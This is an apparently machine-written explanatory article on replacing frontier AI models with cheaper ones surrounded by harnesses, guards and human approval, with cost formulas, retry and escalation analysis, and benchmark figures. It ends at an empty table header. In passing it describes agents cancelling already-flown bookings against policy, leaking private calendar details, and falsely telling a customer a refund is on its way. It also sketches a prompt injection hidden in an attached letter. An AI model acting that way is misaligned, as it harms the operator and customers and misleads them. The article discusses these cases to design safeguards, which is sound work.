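# When a cheaper AI model with stronger external controls can replace a frontier model

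## What is exchanged when a cheaper model replaces a frontier model

Frontier models, the most capable language models on the market at a given time, usually cost the most. Many cheaper models are available, some from the same laboratories and some from competitors. A company that uses a model (a deployer) for work such as answering customers, writing software or processing documents can pay for a frontier model on every task, or it can run a cheaper one and surround it with software and people that check, limit and correct its actions. Whether the second option is a good exchange depends on what the frontier model was contributing, and a buyer who has looked only at the quality of its answers may not know.

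The question became pressing in 2026, as companies' AI bills rose without a matching rise in productivity. In *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad*, O'Brien (2026) described employers that by July had stopped celebrating heavy use and started looking for cheaper models, including Chinese ones.

### One refund request, step by step

Suppose an airline uses an AI agent for customer-service chat. A customer who has already flown the outbound leg of a return booking asks the airline to cancel the booking and refund the $340 fare. Under company rules, the agent cannot cancel a trip once the passenger has flown any part of it, and any refund above $50 needs approval. The customer is fictional, but both rules are examples from *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026), which studies how to make business agents follow company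 policy.

The agent is built around a model. The model's weights are a very large set of numbers that stay fixed during the conversation. They hold what the model learned in training, including any caution it shows with other people's money. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights and lets anyone download and run them. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their frontier models private and sell access to the models.

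The model can only write text, so to look up a booking it needs a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and permissions and carries out its actions. Some papers call this a scaffold. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) defines the harness as the layer between a model and its environment, which here is the airline's booking system. The definition excludes both the model's weights and the environment. Model and harness together make an agent, which Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) defines as a model that directs its own steps and tool use instead of following a fixed script.

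In the simulated airline of τ²-bench, a common test of customer-service agents, the harness first sends the model the customer's message, the airline's written policy and a list of tools. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) lists fourteen tools, including ones that look up a reservation, cancel it, send the customer a certificate or transfer the chat to a human. The model answers with a short structured request to look up the reservation. The harness performs the lookup, adds the record to the transcript and sends the whole transcript back to the model.

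The model now has the record, which settles the case by showing that the passenger has flown the outbound leg. A good next step would be to explain the rule or transfer the customer, and a bad one would be to request a cancellation. Hong and colleagues report that an airline agent on τ²-bench can make this mistake and cancel a flight that the passenger has already taken. A cancellation request doesn't change the booking until the harness executes it, which is why so many controls are placed at that point.

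Laboratories charge for this work by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three quarters of a word. OpenAI charges separate rates per million for input tokens (what the model reads) and output tokens (what it writes), with a lower rate for cached input. Because the harness resends the transcript at every step, agents read far more than they write. In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) ran twelve models on 100 everyday assistant tasks, such as choosing a dinner venue from conflicting records. In the harness that used the fewest input tokens, an attempt averaged 192,000 input tokens and 7,800 output tokens.

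The refund chat is much shorter. Say it takes 30,000 input tokens and 1,500 output tokens, and ignore caching. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, gives the rates for GPT-6.2 Astra as $8 per million tokens in and $40 out, so the chat costs

$$\frac{30{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000} \times \$8 + \frac{1{,}500}{1{,}000{,}000} \times \$40 = \$0.24 + \$0.06 = \$0.30.$$

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends Astra for the hardest projects. GPT-6.2 Sol, the model for everyday work, costs $2 and $10, which brings the chat down to 7.5 cents. GPT-6 Luna costs $0.10 and $0.50 on OpenAI's price list, which brings the chat down to less than half a cent.

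How much a buyer gives up by switching to a cheaper model therefore depends on the model. On the tasks that Koc and colleagues set, GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of attempts at an estimated token cost of $1.10 each, and the slightly older GPT-6.1 Sol passed 61.4% at $0.19. GPT-6 Luna passed 18.8%. On work of that kind, an airline would lose very little capability by moving from Astra to Sol, but most of it by moving to Luna. The laboratories themselves direct customers to lower-tier models for ordinary jobs. Anthropic's product page for its frontier model, *Claude Fable 5.2*, recommends starting with the lower-tier Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday coding and knowledge work.

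### Where safety can sit

Several things could stop the wrongful $340 refund, and one is the model itself. If its developer has trained it to follow the operator's rules and resist pressure from customers, it will read the record and decline. People call this safety "in the weights", and stronger models tend to have more of it. When Hong and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with the later and stronger GPT-5 on τ²-bench, the share of runs that broke a security or safety requirement fell from 52% to 20%. Changing only the model made violations much less common but did not eliminate them.

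The airline's written policy works only if the model follows it, so it is not a separate safeguard. The harness pastes the policy into the text that the model reads, and the model may or may not act on it. Gertler and colleagues class such instructions as information for the model, and say that a mandatory check needs a mechanism outside the model's discretion. If the airline moves to a cheaper model and keeps the same policy text, the new model may follow the policy less reliably.

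External controls are the checks and limits outside the model's weights. The simplest are the harness's permissions. In Anthropic's products, a user can set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". The airline could always allow lookups, require approval for cancellations, and leave out any tool that changes a customer's payment details so that the agent cannot misuse it. A sandbox instead limits which files, networks or systems the agent can reach. Gertler and colleagues point out that even a perfectly isolated process can do something destructive inside its own workspace. For example, an agent confined to the booking system can still cancel the wrong booking.

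A rule-based guard is ordinary program code that blocks actions that break a rule, and it covers only the rules someone has written into it. Here it would read the booking record, find the flown leg and block the cancellation, however persuasive the customer had been. In *LedgerAgent*, Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues (2026) built a customer-service agent that runs this type of check before every action that changes a record.

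Such a rule can't settle every question. Suppose the customer attaches a doctor's letter, and the file contains a hidden instruction to approve the refund and send it to a different card. This is prompt injection, which is text planted in a web page, email or file to make an agent follow someone other than its user. A model-based guard, a second AI model that checks whether the material is acceptable, might catch the instruction, but it might also miss it because it is a language model too and makes errors of its own.

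The last control is human approval. The refund exceeds $50, so the harness holds it until an employee has looked at it. The employee can notice things that no programmer foresaw and can call the customer. But employees must be paid, their review takes time, and their attention can fade. Anthropic observes that users who face repeated approval prompts sometimes tune them out.

### Competence and the avoidance of harm

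A frontier model supplies both competence and harm avoidance, which are easy to confuse because they come in the same product. In airline customer service, competence means finding the right booking, reading the fare rules correctly and giving the customer a correct answer. Avoiding harm means not paying out money the airline does not owe, and not reading one passenger's details to another. *Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by how an agent fails. In a capability failure, the agent cannot operate its environment, perhaps because it calls the wrong tool or misreads a record. In a safety failure, it operates the environment well enough and uses that ability to cause harm.

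A low rate of harm should be read alongside how much work the agent completed, because an agent that does nothing also does no harm. Bisconti and colleagues tested agents with a series of innocent office requests that led up to a harmful one. GPT-5.3 in one harness had an attack success rate (the share of test attacks that achieve the attacker's aim) of only 3.8%, but in that harness it also did less of the harmless work.

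Competent work can also be harmful. Koc and colleagues graded correctness and safety separately on the same tasks. Of the 26,151 attempts that met every correctness requirement, 2,589 (9.9%) still failed a safety requirement. In one task, an agent could properly use a private calendar entry to choose a clinic appointment, then improperly mention that entry in its reply. The 9.9% probably overstates real harm. An answer can fail some safety requirements merely by leaving something out, and when human reviewers rechecked a small sample, they confirmed only 10 of the 17 safety failures that the automated grader had marked. Even half that rate would mean about 1,300 correct attempts were unsafe.

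A model's rank on competence only partly predicts its rank on safety. The three models with the highest pass rates in *ShellBench* also had the lowest rates of safety failure. But Gemini 4 Carbon, fourth with a pass rate of 58.7%, failed a safety requirement in 20.6% of its attempts, while GPT-6.1 Sol, whose pass rate was less than three points higher, failed one in 9.7%. (An attempt had to be safe to pass, so Gemini's competence apart from safety may be closer to Sol's than the pass rates suggest.) *V³AST-Bench* (2026) also found markedly different safety outcomes among coding agents whose models were of comparable competence.

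External controls may replace one of the two contributions and leave the other missing. In the airline example, the rule-based guard blocks the cheaper model's cancellation, so the airline keeps its $340, but the customer still needs a correct answer, which the guard cannot write. The cheaper model may try the same cancellation several more times, or tell the customer that the refund is on its way, which a guard on bookings and payments would not detect. The reverse can also happen if the harness checks each answer for completeness and makes the model try again. The cheaper model may then finish as many requests as the frontier model did, but remain as easy to fool with a doctored letter as before.

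### How much of the work changes hands

In full replacement, the cheaper model handles every request without the frontier model. In delegation, a strong model leads the task and hands parts of it to a cheaper one. For example, the frontier model might decide what to do about the flown leg while the cheaper one gathers the fare rules and drafts the reply. In escalation, a cheaper model starts the task and passes it to a stronger one if it proves too hard. The airline would then pay frontier prices only for the hard cases, provided that the cheaper model, or some check on it, can identify them.

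### Three options to compare

Deployers who have a frontier model with light controls and are considering a cheaper model with heavy controls need at least a third option for a fair comparison, the frontier model with the same heavy controls. Comparing only the first two changes the model and the controls at the same time. If the new arrangement turns out safer, the controls may account for all of the improvement, and the cheaper model may be less safe than the frontier model would be under the same controls.

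Invented figures for 10,000 refund chats show how much difference this can make. The token costs use the prices calculated above for GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Option | Wrongful refunds | Token cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper model, heavy controls | 20 | $750 |
| Frontier model, light controls | 50 | $3,000 |
| Frontier model, heavy controls | 5 | $3,000 |

Compared with the frontier model under light controls, the cheaper model saves $2,250 in tokens and lets through 30 fewer wrongful refunds, though the airline must still pay for the stronger controls. Compared with the frontier model under heavy controls, it saves the same $2,250 but lets through 15 more wrongful refunds. At $340 each, those refunds cost $5,100, so the replacement loses money. If the airline's code capped every refund at $50, the 15 extra mistakes would cost at most $750, and the replacement would save money.

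A company that cannot afford the frontier model can in practice choose only the first row. The third row is still useful because it shows the extra harm the company is accepting. Where mistakes are easy to reverse, a fourth option, the cheaper model with light controls, may be good enough.

"The same controls" is also a slightly idealised phrase. Bisconti and colleagues found that the effect of a harness differed from model to model, so a guard that works well around Astra may work less well around Sol. Tests should therefore cover a whole configuration, meaning a specific model, harness and set of controls. Configurations should be compared on the work they complete and on their residual failure rate, which is the share of tasks in which harm still occurs after all the controls have acted.

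## Counting the full cost of each option

Companies want finished work, so they should compare options by the cost per completed task, not the price per million tokens. That cost covers everything the company spends to get one acceptable result, including retries, checks and human work. A model with cheap tokens can easily cost more by this measure.

### What goes into the figure

Suppose an agent attempts every task and an employee finishes the ones it fails. Every task then ends in an acceptable result, at an average cost of

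$$C = n\,(m + h + g) + (1-p)\,H + \frac{F}{V}$$

where

- $m$ is the cost of the tokens the model needs for the work itself, per attempt;
- $h$ is harness overhead, the extra tokens that the harness sends with each attempt, such as tool descriptions and standing instructions;
- $g$ is the cost of checking an attempt, including calls to model-based guards and employees' time on approvals;
- $n$ is the average number of attempts per task;
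- $p$ is the share of tasks that the agent eventually completes acceptably;
- $H$ is the cost of having a person finish a failed task;
- $F$ is the fixed cost of building, testing and maintaining the configuration, and $V$ is the number of tasks that share it.

The cost of checks varies widely. A model-based guard that reads 20,000 tokens per attempt adds 0.2 cents at GPT-6 Luna's price of $0.10 per million tokens, and 16 cents at GPT-6.2 Astra's price of $8. Each human approval usually costs more than either. Two minutes of an employee's time at $30 an hour costs $1, so sending one task in ten for approval adds an average of 10 cents per task. A guard also adds cost when it blocks a good answer, because this lowers $p$ and someone has to finish the task by hand.

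Fixed costs matter most to small deployers. A $60,000 set of controls adds $3 per task over 20,000 tasks, but 3 cents per task over two million. $H$ is easy to underestimate because an employee who takes over a half-finished task may first have to work out what the agent did and undo it. The full cost also includes losses from harm, such as a wrongful refund.

### A cheaper model that costs more

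In this hypothetical example, each model gets one attempt at each task, the model cost includes overhead and checks, and a person completes each failed task for $5.

| | Cheaper model | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Model cost per task | $0.20 | $1.10 |
| Success rate | 60% | 90% |
| Human completion per task | 40% × $5 = $2.00 | 10% × $5 = $0.50 |
| **Total per completed task** | **$2.20** | **$1.60** |

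The frontier model costs more than five times as much to run, yet it is the cheaper option by 60 cents. Most of the money goes on the employee. The result depends on $H$, and the two options cost the same when

$$0.20 + 0.4H = 1.10 + 0.1H, \quad\text{so}\quad H = \frac{1.10 - 0.20}{0.9 - 0.6} = \$3.$$

The cheaper model has the lower total cost only if human completion costs less than $3, or six minutes of work at $30 an hour. In general, the break-even cost of human completion is the difference in model cost divided by the difference in success rate. When two models succeed almost equally often, the cheaper one nearly always costs less overall. With the costs and pass rates that Koc and colleagues measured for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol in *ShellBench*, Astra would have the lower total cost only if human completion cost more than $80.

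Some comparisons leave out the cost of the employee and divide the model cost by the success rate, which gives $0.33 per completed task for the cheaper model and $1.22 for the frontier model. But the cheaper model leaves 40% of the tasks undone. That might be fine for sorting sales leads, where a company can drop the failures, but not when customers are waiting for an answer.

Retries can also change the result. If the cheaper model retries each failed task once, its average model cost rises to $0.28. If the retry succeeds as often as the first attempt, 60% of the time, 84% of tasks get done and the total falls to $1.08. The frontier model would cost $1.26 if its retries also succeeded as often as its first attempts. This assumption is optimistic, because tasks that a model has failed once are harder than average. To beat the frontier model's single attempt at $1.60, the cheaper model's retry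 has to succeed on more than 34% of the failures. Something also has to detect each failure, so a wrong answer that looks right won't trigger a retry.

Fixed costs determine how many tasks a company must process before the cheaper model saves money. Suppose human completion costs only $2. The cheaper model now costs $1.00 per task and the frontier model $1.30, a saving of 30 cents. If the cheaper model needs $60,000 of engineering that the frontier model does not, the company must process 200,000 tasks to recover that cost.

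### Paying for the same text again and again

Because the harness resends the transcript at every step, the cost of reading grows faster than the number of steps. Say an agent starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, and each step adds 1,000 more. Over $N$ steps the model reads

$$5{,}000\,N + 1{,}000\,\frac{N(N-1)}{2}$$

tokens. For 20 steps that is 290,000 tokens, although the transcript at the last step is only 24,000 tokens long. For 40 steps it is 980,000. An agent that takes twice as many steps to do the same job therefore reads more than three times as much, which is bad news for a weaker model that wanders.

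Prompt caching makes this affordable. The provider saves its processing of the text at the start of a request and charges a lower rate for that text when the next request begins with exactly the same text. In the 20-step example, 266,000 of the 290,000 tokens are repeats. The savings depend on the provider's discount, which can change which of two models is cheaper. The table prices that example, with 10,000 tokens of output, at the developers' rates listed by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026). DeepSeek V4 Pro is an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and GPT-5.4 mini is one of OpenAI's cheaper models.

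| | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| New input, per million tokens | $0.75 | $1.74 |
| Cached input, per million tokens | $0.075 | $0.0145 |
| Output, per million tokens | $4.50 | $3.48 |
| 20-step task without caching | $0.26 | $0.54 |
| 20-step task with every repeat cached | $0.083 | $0.080 |

Without caching, DeepSeek's model costs about twice as much as OpenAI's. With perfect caching, it is slightly cheaper, and its price advantage would grow on longer tasks because more of the input is repeated.

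Agents can reuse almost all of their input from the cache, but a small software change can prevent this. *Does your harness matter more than your model?*, a 2026 study by the Belgian research institute imec, compares three coding harnesses running open-weight models. On average, they reused between 94% and 97% of their input from the cache. During the tests, a new version of Anthropic's Claude Code harness cut its rate from 97% to 30%. It changed text near the start of the prompt, so nothing after that text matched the saved copy. A patch fixed the problem. If a provider charges a tenth of the normal price for cached input, a drop of that size would make a company's input bill about six times as large. A control that writes the time or a fresh risk score at the top of every prompt would have the same effect, but adding it at the end would leave the cache intact.

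### One model, one task and a 139-fold difference

In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026) ran the same task in seven harnesses with five models, though not in every combination. The agent had to find a reported issue in a private GitHub repository, create a branch, apply a supplied patch, commit the change, open a pull request and count the files in a folder. The researchers reset the repository before every run. Afterwards they checked it for the branch, the patch and the pull request, and compared the file count with the true one, rather than relying on the agents' reports of success. They measured cost in input tokens.

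They also varied how the agent reached GitHub. On the command line, it typed commands that the model already knew from training. Five of the harnesses could instead use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside services. MCP gave the model a catalogue of 44 tools with written descriptions, and four of the five harnesses sent the whole catalogue again with every request.

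The smallest model, the open-weight Qwen3.6-27B, has 27 billion parameters and can run on a single workstation. It completed the task in all seven harnesses, at very different costs:

| Harness and connection | Input tokens | Multiple of the cheapest |
|---|---|---|
| Tau, command line | 17,416 | 1 |
| Codex, command line | 83,247 | 4.8 |
| qwen-code, command line | 306,490 | 17.6 |
| Codex, MCP | 2,418,828 | 139 |

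The 139-fold gap combines a change of harness with a change of connection. On the command line alone, the gap between harnesses was about 18-fold. The rest comes from one run in which Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, used MCP. The model repeated itself over 108 tool calls and used 29 times as many tokens as it had in Codex on the command line. That run was unusual, because in 13 pairs of runs with the same model and harness, the median run with MCP used slightly fewer tokens than its command-line counterpart.

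These results come from a single task, on a service with a mature command-line program. Tau is a deliberately minimal harness, which suits a short and fully specified job. On longer or vaguer work, the tools and instructions that made the larger harnesses expensive might be worth their cost. Most configurations in the main experiment also ran only once. When the researchers repeated the runs of the two models on their own hardware, the same configuration typically varied by a factor of 1.5, and at most by 5.4. Both 18 and 139 are well outside that range, so it's safe to conclude that the harness can matter a great deal, but not that Tau will be 18 times cheaper on other work.

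The median failed run used about twice as many input tokens as the median successful one, so a company that estimates $m + h$ from its successful runs alone will underestimate it. If a successful run costs 14 cents and a failed run costs 28, a model that succeeds 60% of the time costs an average of about 20 cents per attempt.

The differences look smaller among popular harnesses on a wider set of coding tasks. imec ran 64 such tasks in Codex, Claude Code and Pi, using two open-weight models on GPUs priced by the hour. Each combination of harness and model solved between 44% and 52% of the tasks. With Qwen3.8-27B, GPU time for the whole set cost roughly $9 to $10 in every harness. With the larger GLM-5.3-Flash, it cost $22.80 in Codex and about $45 in each of the others. Codex solved 33 tasks with GLM-5.3-Flash and the others solved 32 each, so the cost per solved task was $0.69 in Codex and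 $1.41 in the others. imec reports $0.35 and $0.70 per resolved task, but those figures come from dividing by all 64 tasks.

Pi's real cost may have been higher still. In some runs, one or two of its agents got stuck repeating themselves until they hit a four-hour limit, and imec left those runs out. A company renting GPUs by the hour would have to pay for such runs, so it needs a limit on steps or time well below four hours.

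### What a higher success rate costs

In Codex, GLM-5.3-Flash solved two more of imec's tasks than Qwen3.8-27B did, for about $13 more, or nearly $7 per extra task. By the break-even rule, the larger model saves money only if a person would charge more than that to finish a task. Even this conclusion is uncertain, because a lead of two tasks in 64 could be luck.

The most expensive model is often poor value on such tests. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs, testing nine models on nine benchmarks that covered coding, web navigation, scientific research and customer service. For each benchmark, they plotted accuracy against cost and drew a frontier through the agents that gave the best accuracy for the money. The most expensive model reached the frontier on only one benchmark. Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose tokens cost less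 than a hundredth as much as those of Claude Opus 4.1, reached it on seven.

The harness also affected cost and accuracy. On a web-navigation benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4 in one harness cost $1,577 and GPT-5 in another cost $171, but their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. Harnesses built for a particular benchmark were usually more accurate than a general-purpose one (in 11 of 12 comparisons on a set of software bugs), although the general-purpose harness usually cost less to run. Paying for more reasoning effort from the same model left its accuracy unchanged or lowered it in 21 of 36 comparisons.

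The models date from 2025 and their prices have changed, so the rankings are out of date. A place on the frontier also doesn't make an agent a good buy, because the frontier includes only the cost of running the agent and leaves out the cost of failed tasks. Kapoor and colleagues even include the option of running no agent, with zero accuracy at zero cost. A very cheap agent that is often wrong can therefore be on the frontier and still be the worst choice for a company that pays $5 to repair each failure.

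Even among models of similar ability, the one with lower token prices can cost more to use. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, reported that one US model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek V3.1 to perform at a similar level on 13 benchmarks, despite DeepSeek's reputation at the time for being cheap.

By May 2026 the result had largely reversed. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only US model it found with comparable performance and token prices. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. CAISI calculated these costs only from tasks that both models solved, so they exclude the cost of failed attempts. This probably matters little here, because the two models had similar success rates.

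The cost of having a person complete the tasks a model fails matters when comparing a cheaper model with a frontier model. On a benchmark of real software bugs, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 74% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 81%. At those rates, GPT-5.5 saves money overall only if human completion costs more than about $14 for each extra dollar GPT-5.5 costs per task. On hard cybersecurity challenges, DeepSeek solved 32% (partly estimated) and GPT-5.5 solved 71%, so the threshold falls to about $2.60. The same company could sensibly use DeepSeek to fix bugs and GPT-5.5 for cybersecurity work.

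### How fast prices fall, and what that does to controls

All these figures go out of date quickly. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI, the research group that published Roodman's report, found declines of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance.

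Roodman and Bye (2026) report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that in early 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question. The price of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new, by 66% a quarter, and the decline slows to 32% a quarter after two years.

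Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline. Zhu matched thousands of posted prices with estimates of each model's capability to measure how the price per token changed across the whole market at constant capability. That price fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 59%, but it didn't fall at all in the first seven months of 2026. Zhu could not establish whether the price per completed task had fallen, because the token counts came from a single measurement in mid-2026.

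The two estimates differ because they measure different things. Roodman follows the cheapest way to reach a fixed score, while Zhu follows typical list prices. A company with a narrow, stable task that is willing to change models often can expect a rate closer to Roodman's, at least if its work resembles a benchmark. A company that stays with one model will see almost none of the decline, because Zhu found that the prices of models already on sale fell by only about 7% a year. Nearly all of the improvement came from new models that were more capable than existing ones and cost about the same.

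Falling token prices also affect which option costs less, because the cost of employees' time doesn't fall at the same rate. In the invented example, if both models' prices fell 13-fold, the cheaper model's total would drop from $2.20 to $2.02 and the frontier model's from $1.60 to $0.58. The break-even cost of human completion would drop from $3 to 23 cents, so the frontier model would cost less overall in almost any case where employees have to complete failed tasks.

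Falling token prices are a problem for anyone planning to spend heavily on controls to make up for a weaker model. In the version of the example where human completion costs $2, the cheaper model saves 30 cents a task but requires $60,000 of extra engineering. At 20,000 tasks a month, the company recovers the $60,000 in ten months if prices don't change. But the saving disappears once token prices for both levels of capability have fallen by a third.

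If prices fall smoothly at Zhu's average rate, that takes nine and a half months, and by then the company has recovered only about $27,000. At Roodman's rate, it takes less than two months and the company recovers about $5,000. If prices stay flat, as Zhu found for early 2026, the investment pays off. Nobody can know in advance which will happen, so a company should be wary of controls that need most of a year to pay for themselves. Another Epoch AI essay argues that the cost of using a new capability can be significant in the short run but is unlikely to persist.

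Code that catches the cheaper model's typical mistakes and makes it try again is worth little once a more capable model costs the same, but a rule that blocks refunds on flights already taken is useful with any model. The company would want that rule with the frontier model too, so the comparison should include its cost under both options. Changing models also adds a cost, because the company has to test the new configuration before relying on it.

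## Getting the work done with a cheaper model

Deployers have three common ways to reduce a cheaper model's failures and the human work those failures create: retrying until a check accepts the result, escalating, and delegating. All three improve competence, but they don't replace guards that screen for harm.

### Retrying until a check accepts the result

Suppose a company has a cheaper model write short programs and checks them with automatic tests. A harness runs the tests on the first attempt and delivers the program if it passes. Otherwise it discards the program and has the model write another. Let $p$ be the probability that an attempt is right and $f$ the probability that the tests accept a wrong one. Assume for now that the tests accept every right one.

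An attempt gets through if it is right, which has probability $p$, or if it is wrong and the tests miss the error, which has probability $(1-p)f$. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is therefore

$$\frac{(1-p)f}{p+(1-p)f}.$$

Suppose the tests accept 5% of wrong programs ($f=0.05$). If 30% of attempts are right ($p=0.3$), 100 attempts produce 30 right programs and 70 wrong ones. The tests accept all 30 right programs and 3.5 of the wrong ones, so 10.4% of accepted programs are wrong. With $p=0.6$, the tests accept 60 right programs and 2 wrong ones, and the share that is wrong falls to 3.2%.

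The number of retries does not appear in the formula. Each retry has the same odds as the one before, so a program that passes on the tenth attempt is as likely to be wrong as one that passes on the first. Retries only make it more likely that some program passes. With $p=0.3$, one attempt produces an accepted program 34% of the time, five attempts 87% and ten attempts 98%. But however many times it retries, the company gets correct programs for at most 89.6% of its tasks. A frontier model that is right 92% of the time on its first attempt would do better, even without tests.

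Real checks also reject some right answers. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula that allows for this. If the check accepts right answers with probability $\tau$, the probability of delivering a right answer within $N$ attempts is

$$S_N = \frac{\tau p}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right), \quad\text{where}\quad s = \tau p + (1-p)f.$$

As $N$ grows, this approaches $\tau p/s$, the share of accepted answers that are correct. If the tests in the first example also rejected one in five correct programs, the share of accepted programs that are wrong would rise from 10.4% to 12.7%.

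Both formulas assume that attempts at a task are independent, and the percentages above also assume that every task is equally hard. Independence is a reasonable approximation if the harness starts each attempt afresh. Equal difficulty is usually false, and this makes retrying look much safer than it is. Suppose the model still gets 30% of attempts right on average, but half the tasks are easy ($p=0.58$) and half are nearly impossible for it ($p=0.02$). With $f$ at 5%:

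| Attempts allowed | Tasks with an accepted answer | Accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 10.4% |
| 5 | 65% | 19.2% |
| 20 | 88% | 32.7% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 37.3% |

The first row matches the earlier result, but the error rate rises in the rows after it. The easy tasks pass within a few attempts, so nearly all the later retries are on hard tasks, where 71% of the answers that pass are wrong.

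In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models of varying ability write solutions to two sets of short programming problems. They kept the solutions that passed each benchmark's own tests and ran those against a much larger hidden set of tests. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing solutions that were wrong. For many of the weaker models, that share was so high that unlimited retries could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o.

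They also calculated how many attempts are worth making when accepting a wrong answer does damage. If the damage is four times the value of a right answer, the best number was five or fewer for all four models they examined, even if computing were free. If the damage is high enough, the best number is zero. The models are now old, but the argument does not depend on which models a company uses.

Mathematics problems show the same unevenness. In data that Iyengar analysed, Llama-3-8B solved an average problem 27% of the time. If all problems were equally hard, that would give it a 96% chance of at least one right answer in ten attempts. The measured figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports that human experts rechecked answers that an automatic check had accepted, and found that more of them were wrong when the model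 had needed more attempts. A sensible harness therefore stops after a few attempts and sends the task to a person or a stronger model.

The value of $f$ also depends on the model, so a company that changes models has to measure it again. On one of the programming benchmarks, Iyengar found that the tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong answers from Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes are harder to catch. In the invented example, the better model ($p=0.6$) would lose its whole advantage if the tests accepted 17.5% of its wrong programs instead of 5%.

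Asking several AI judges instead of one may not help much. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics benchmark fooled at least six of the eight judges, and taking a majority of nine judgments instead of one made almost no difference. On hard science questions, the same change helped by as much as 4.8 percentage points.

A check can even make results worse if nothing follows a rejection. When Iyengar applied an AI check to single attempts at fixing real software bugs, the share of bugs fixed fell from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the check rejected good fixes and the agent had no second attempt. Good automatic checks are also hard to write. An audit in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) found 28 defects in the checks for a set of software-revival tasks. Of these, 24 caused the checks to reject good work and two caused them to accept bad work.

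### Escalating the hard tasks

Escalation requires a way to recognise hard tasks. In a cascade, the cheaper model answers first, and the harness passes the request to a stronger model if the answer's confidence score is too low. That score often comes from the probabilities the model assigned to the words in its answer. A router instead picks a model before either has answered.

In the refund chat, GPT-6.2 Sol cost 7.5 cents and GPT-6.2 Astra cost 30 cents. A cascade runs Sol on every chat and Astra only on those that escalate, so it saves money if fewer than 75% escalate. At 30%, the average cost is 16.5 cents, a little over half of Astra's price. The main risk is that Sol is confident in a wrong answer, so the chat doesn't escalate. If Sol gets 20 of 100 chats wrong and 15 of those are among the 30 that escalate, five wrong answers go straight to customers, and Astra may get some of the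 other 15 wrong too.

FrugalGPT was an early cascade, and RouteLLM was an early router. According to *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), the best version of RouteLLM could close half the quality gap between GPT-4 and Mixtral, a cheaper open-weight model, while sending only 13.4% of queries to GPT-4. But RouteLLM set its quality targets as averages over all traffic, and *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) points out that a router can meet such a target while consistently serving a minority of users poorly. For example, an airline's router could do well overall but send every complicated refund request to the wrong model.

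Later routers have had mixed results. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) compares ten methods on more than 400,000 records covering 33 models. Most performed about equally well, and several recent ones, including widely used commercial routers, did not reliably beat a simple baseline. All fell far short of a perfect router. In *LLMRouter* (2026), the best router depended on how much weight the buyer gave to cost. In *RLCascadeRouter* (2026), one of the better recent results, a learned cascade scored 2.17 points higher than GPT-5 alone and cost 31.6% less. A combination can beat its strongest model because cheaper models solve some problems that the strongest one gets wrong.

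A cascade rarely needs more than two models. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) tested cascades built from a pool of eight models on five benchmarks of question answering, mathematics and programming. At the same budget, two-model cascades were on average 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model. Allowing a third, fourth or fifth model brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons, and the gain never exceeded 0.43 points.

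Bouchard traced this to the confidence scores. Escalation helps only when the first model is wrong and the next one is right, but a low score often means the question is hard for every model. In simulations, a third model did help on four of the five benchmarks if the score was accurate and reflected only the current model's own mistakes. The gain disappeared when an equally accurate score also reflected difficulty the models shared. A deployer should therefore measure the stronger model's success rate on escalated tasks, which may be much lower than its overall rate.

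### A cheaper model that asks for advice

Agents can escalate partially, with the cheaper model keeping the task and calling a stronger one for help when uncertain. Fireworks AI's *Open-source agents with frontier advisors* (2026) describes a test of this arrangement with Harvey, a legal AI company. Fireworks has a commercial interest in the result because it sells access to the open-weight models in the test.

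The test used 100 tasks from Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, in which an agent works through a client's documents and produces a finished piece of legal work. The agent passes a task only if the work meets every criterion. The cheaper model was the open-weight GLM 5.1, and the adviser was Claude Opus 4.7, one of Anthropic's strongest models at the time.

| Configuration | Tasks passed, of 100 | Model cost for all 100 |
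|---|---|---|
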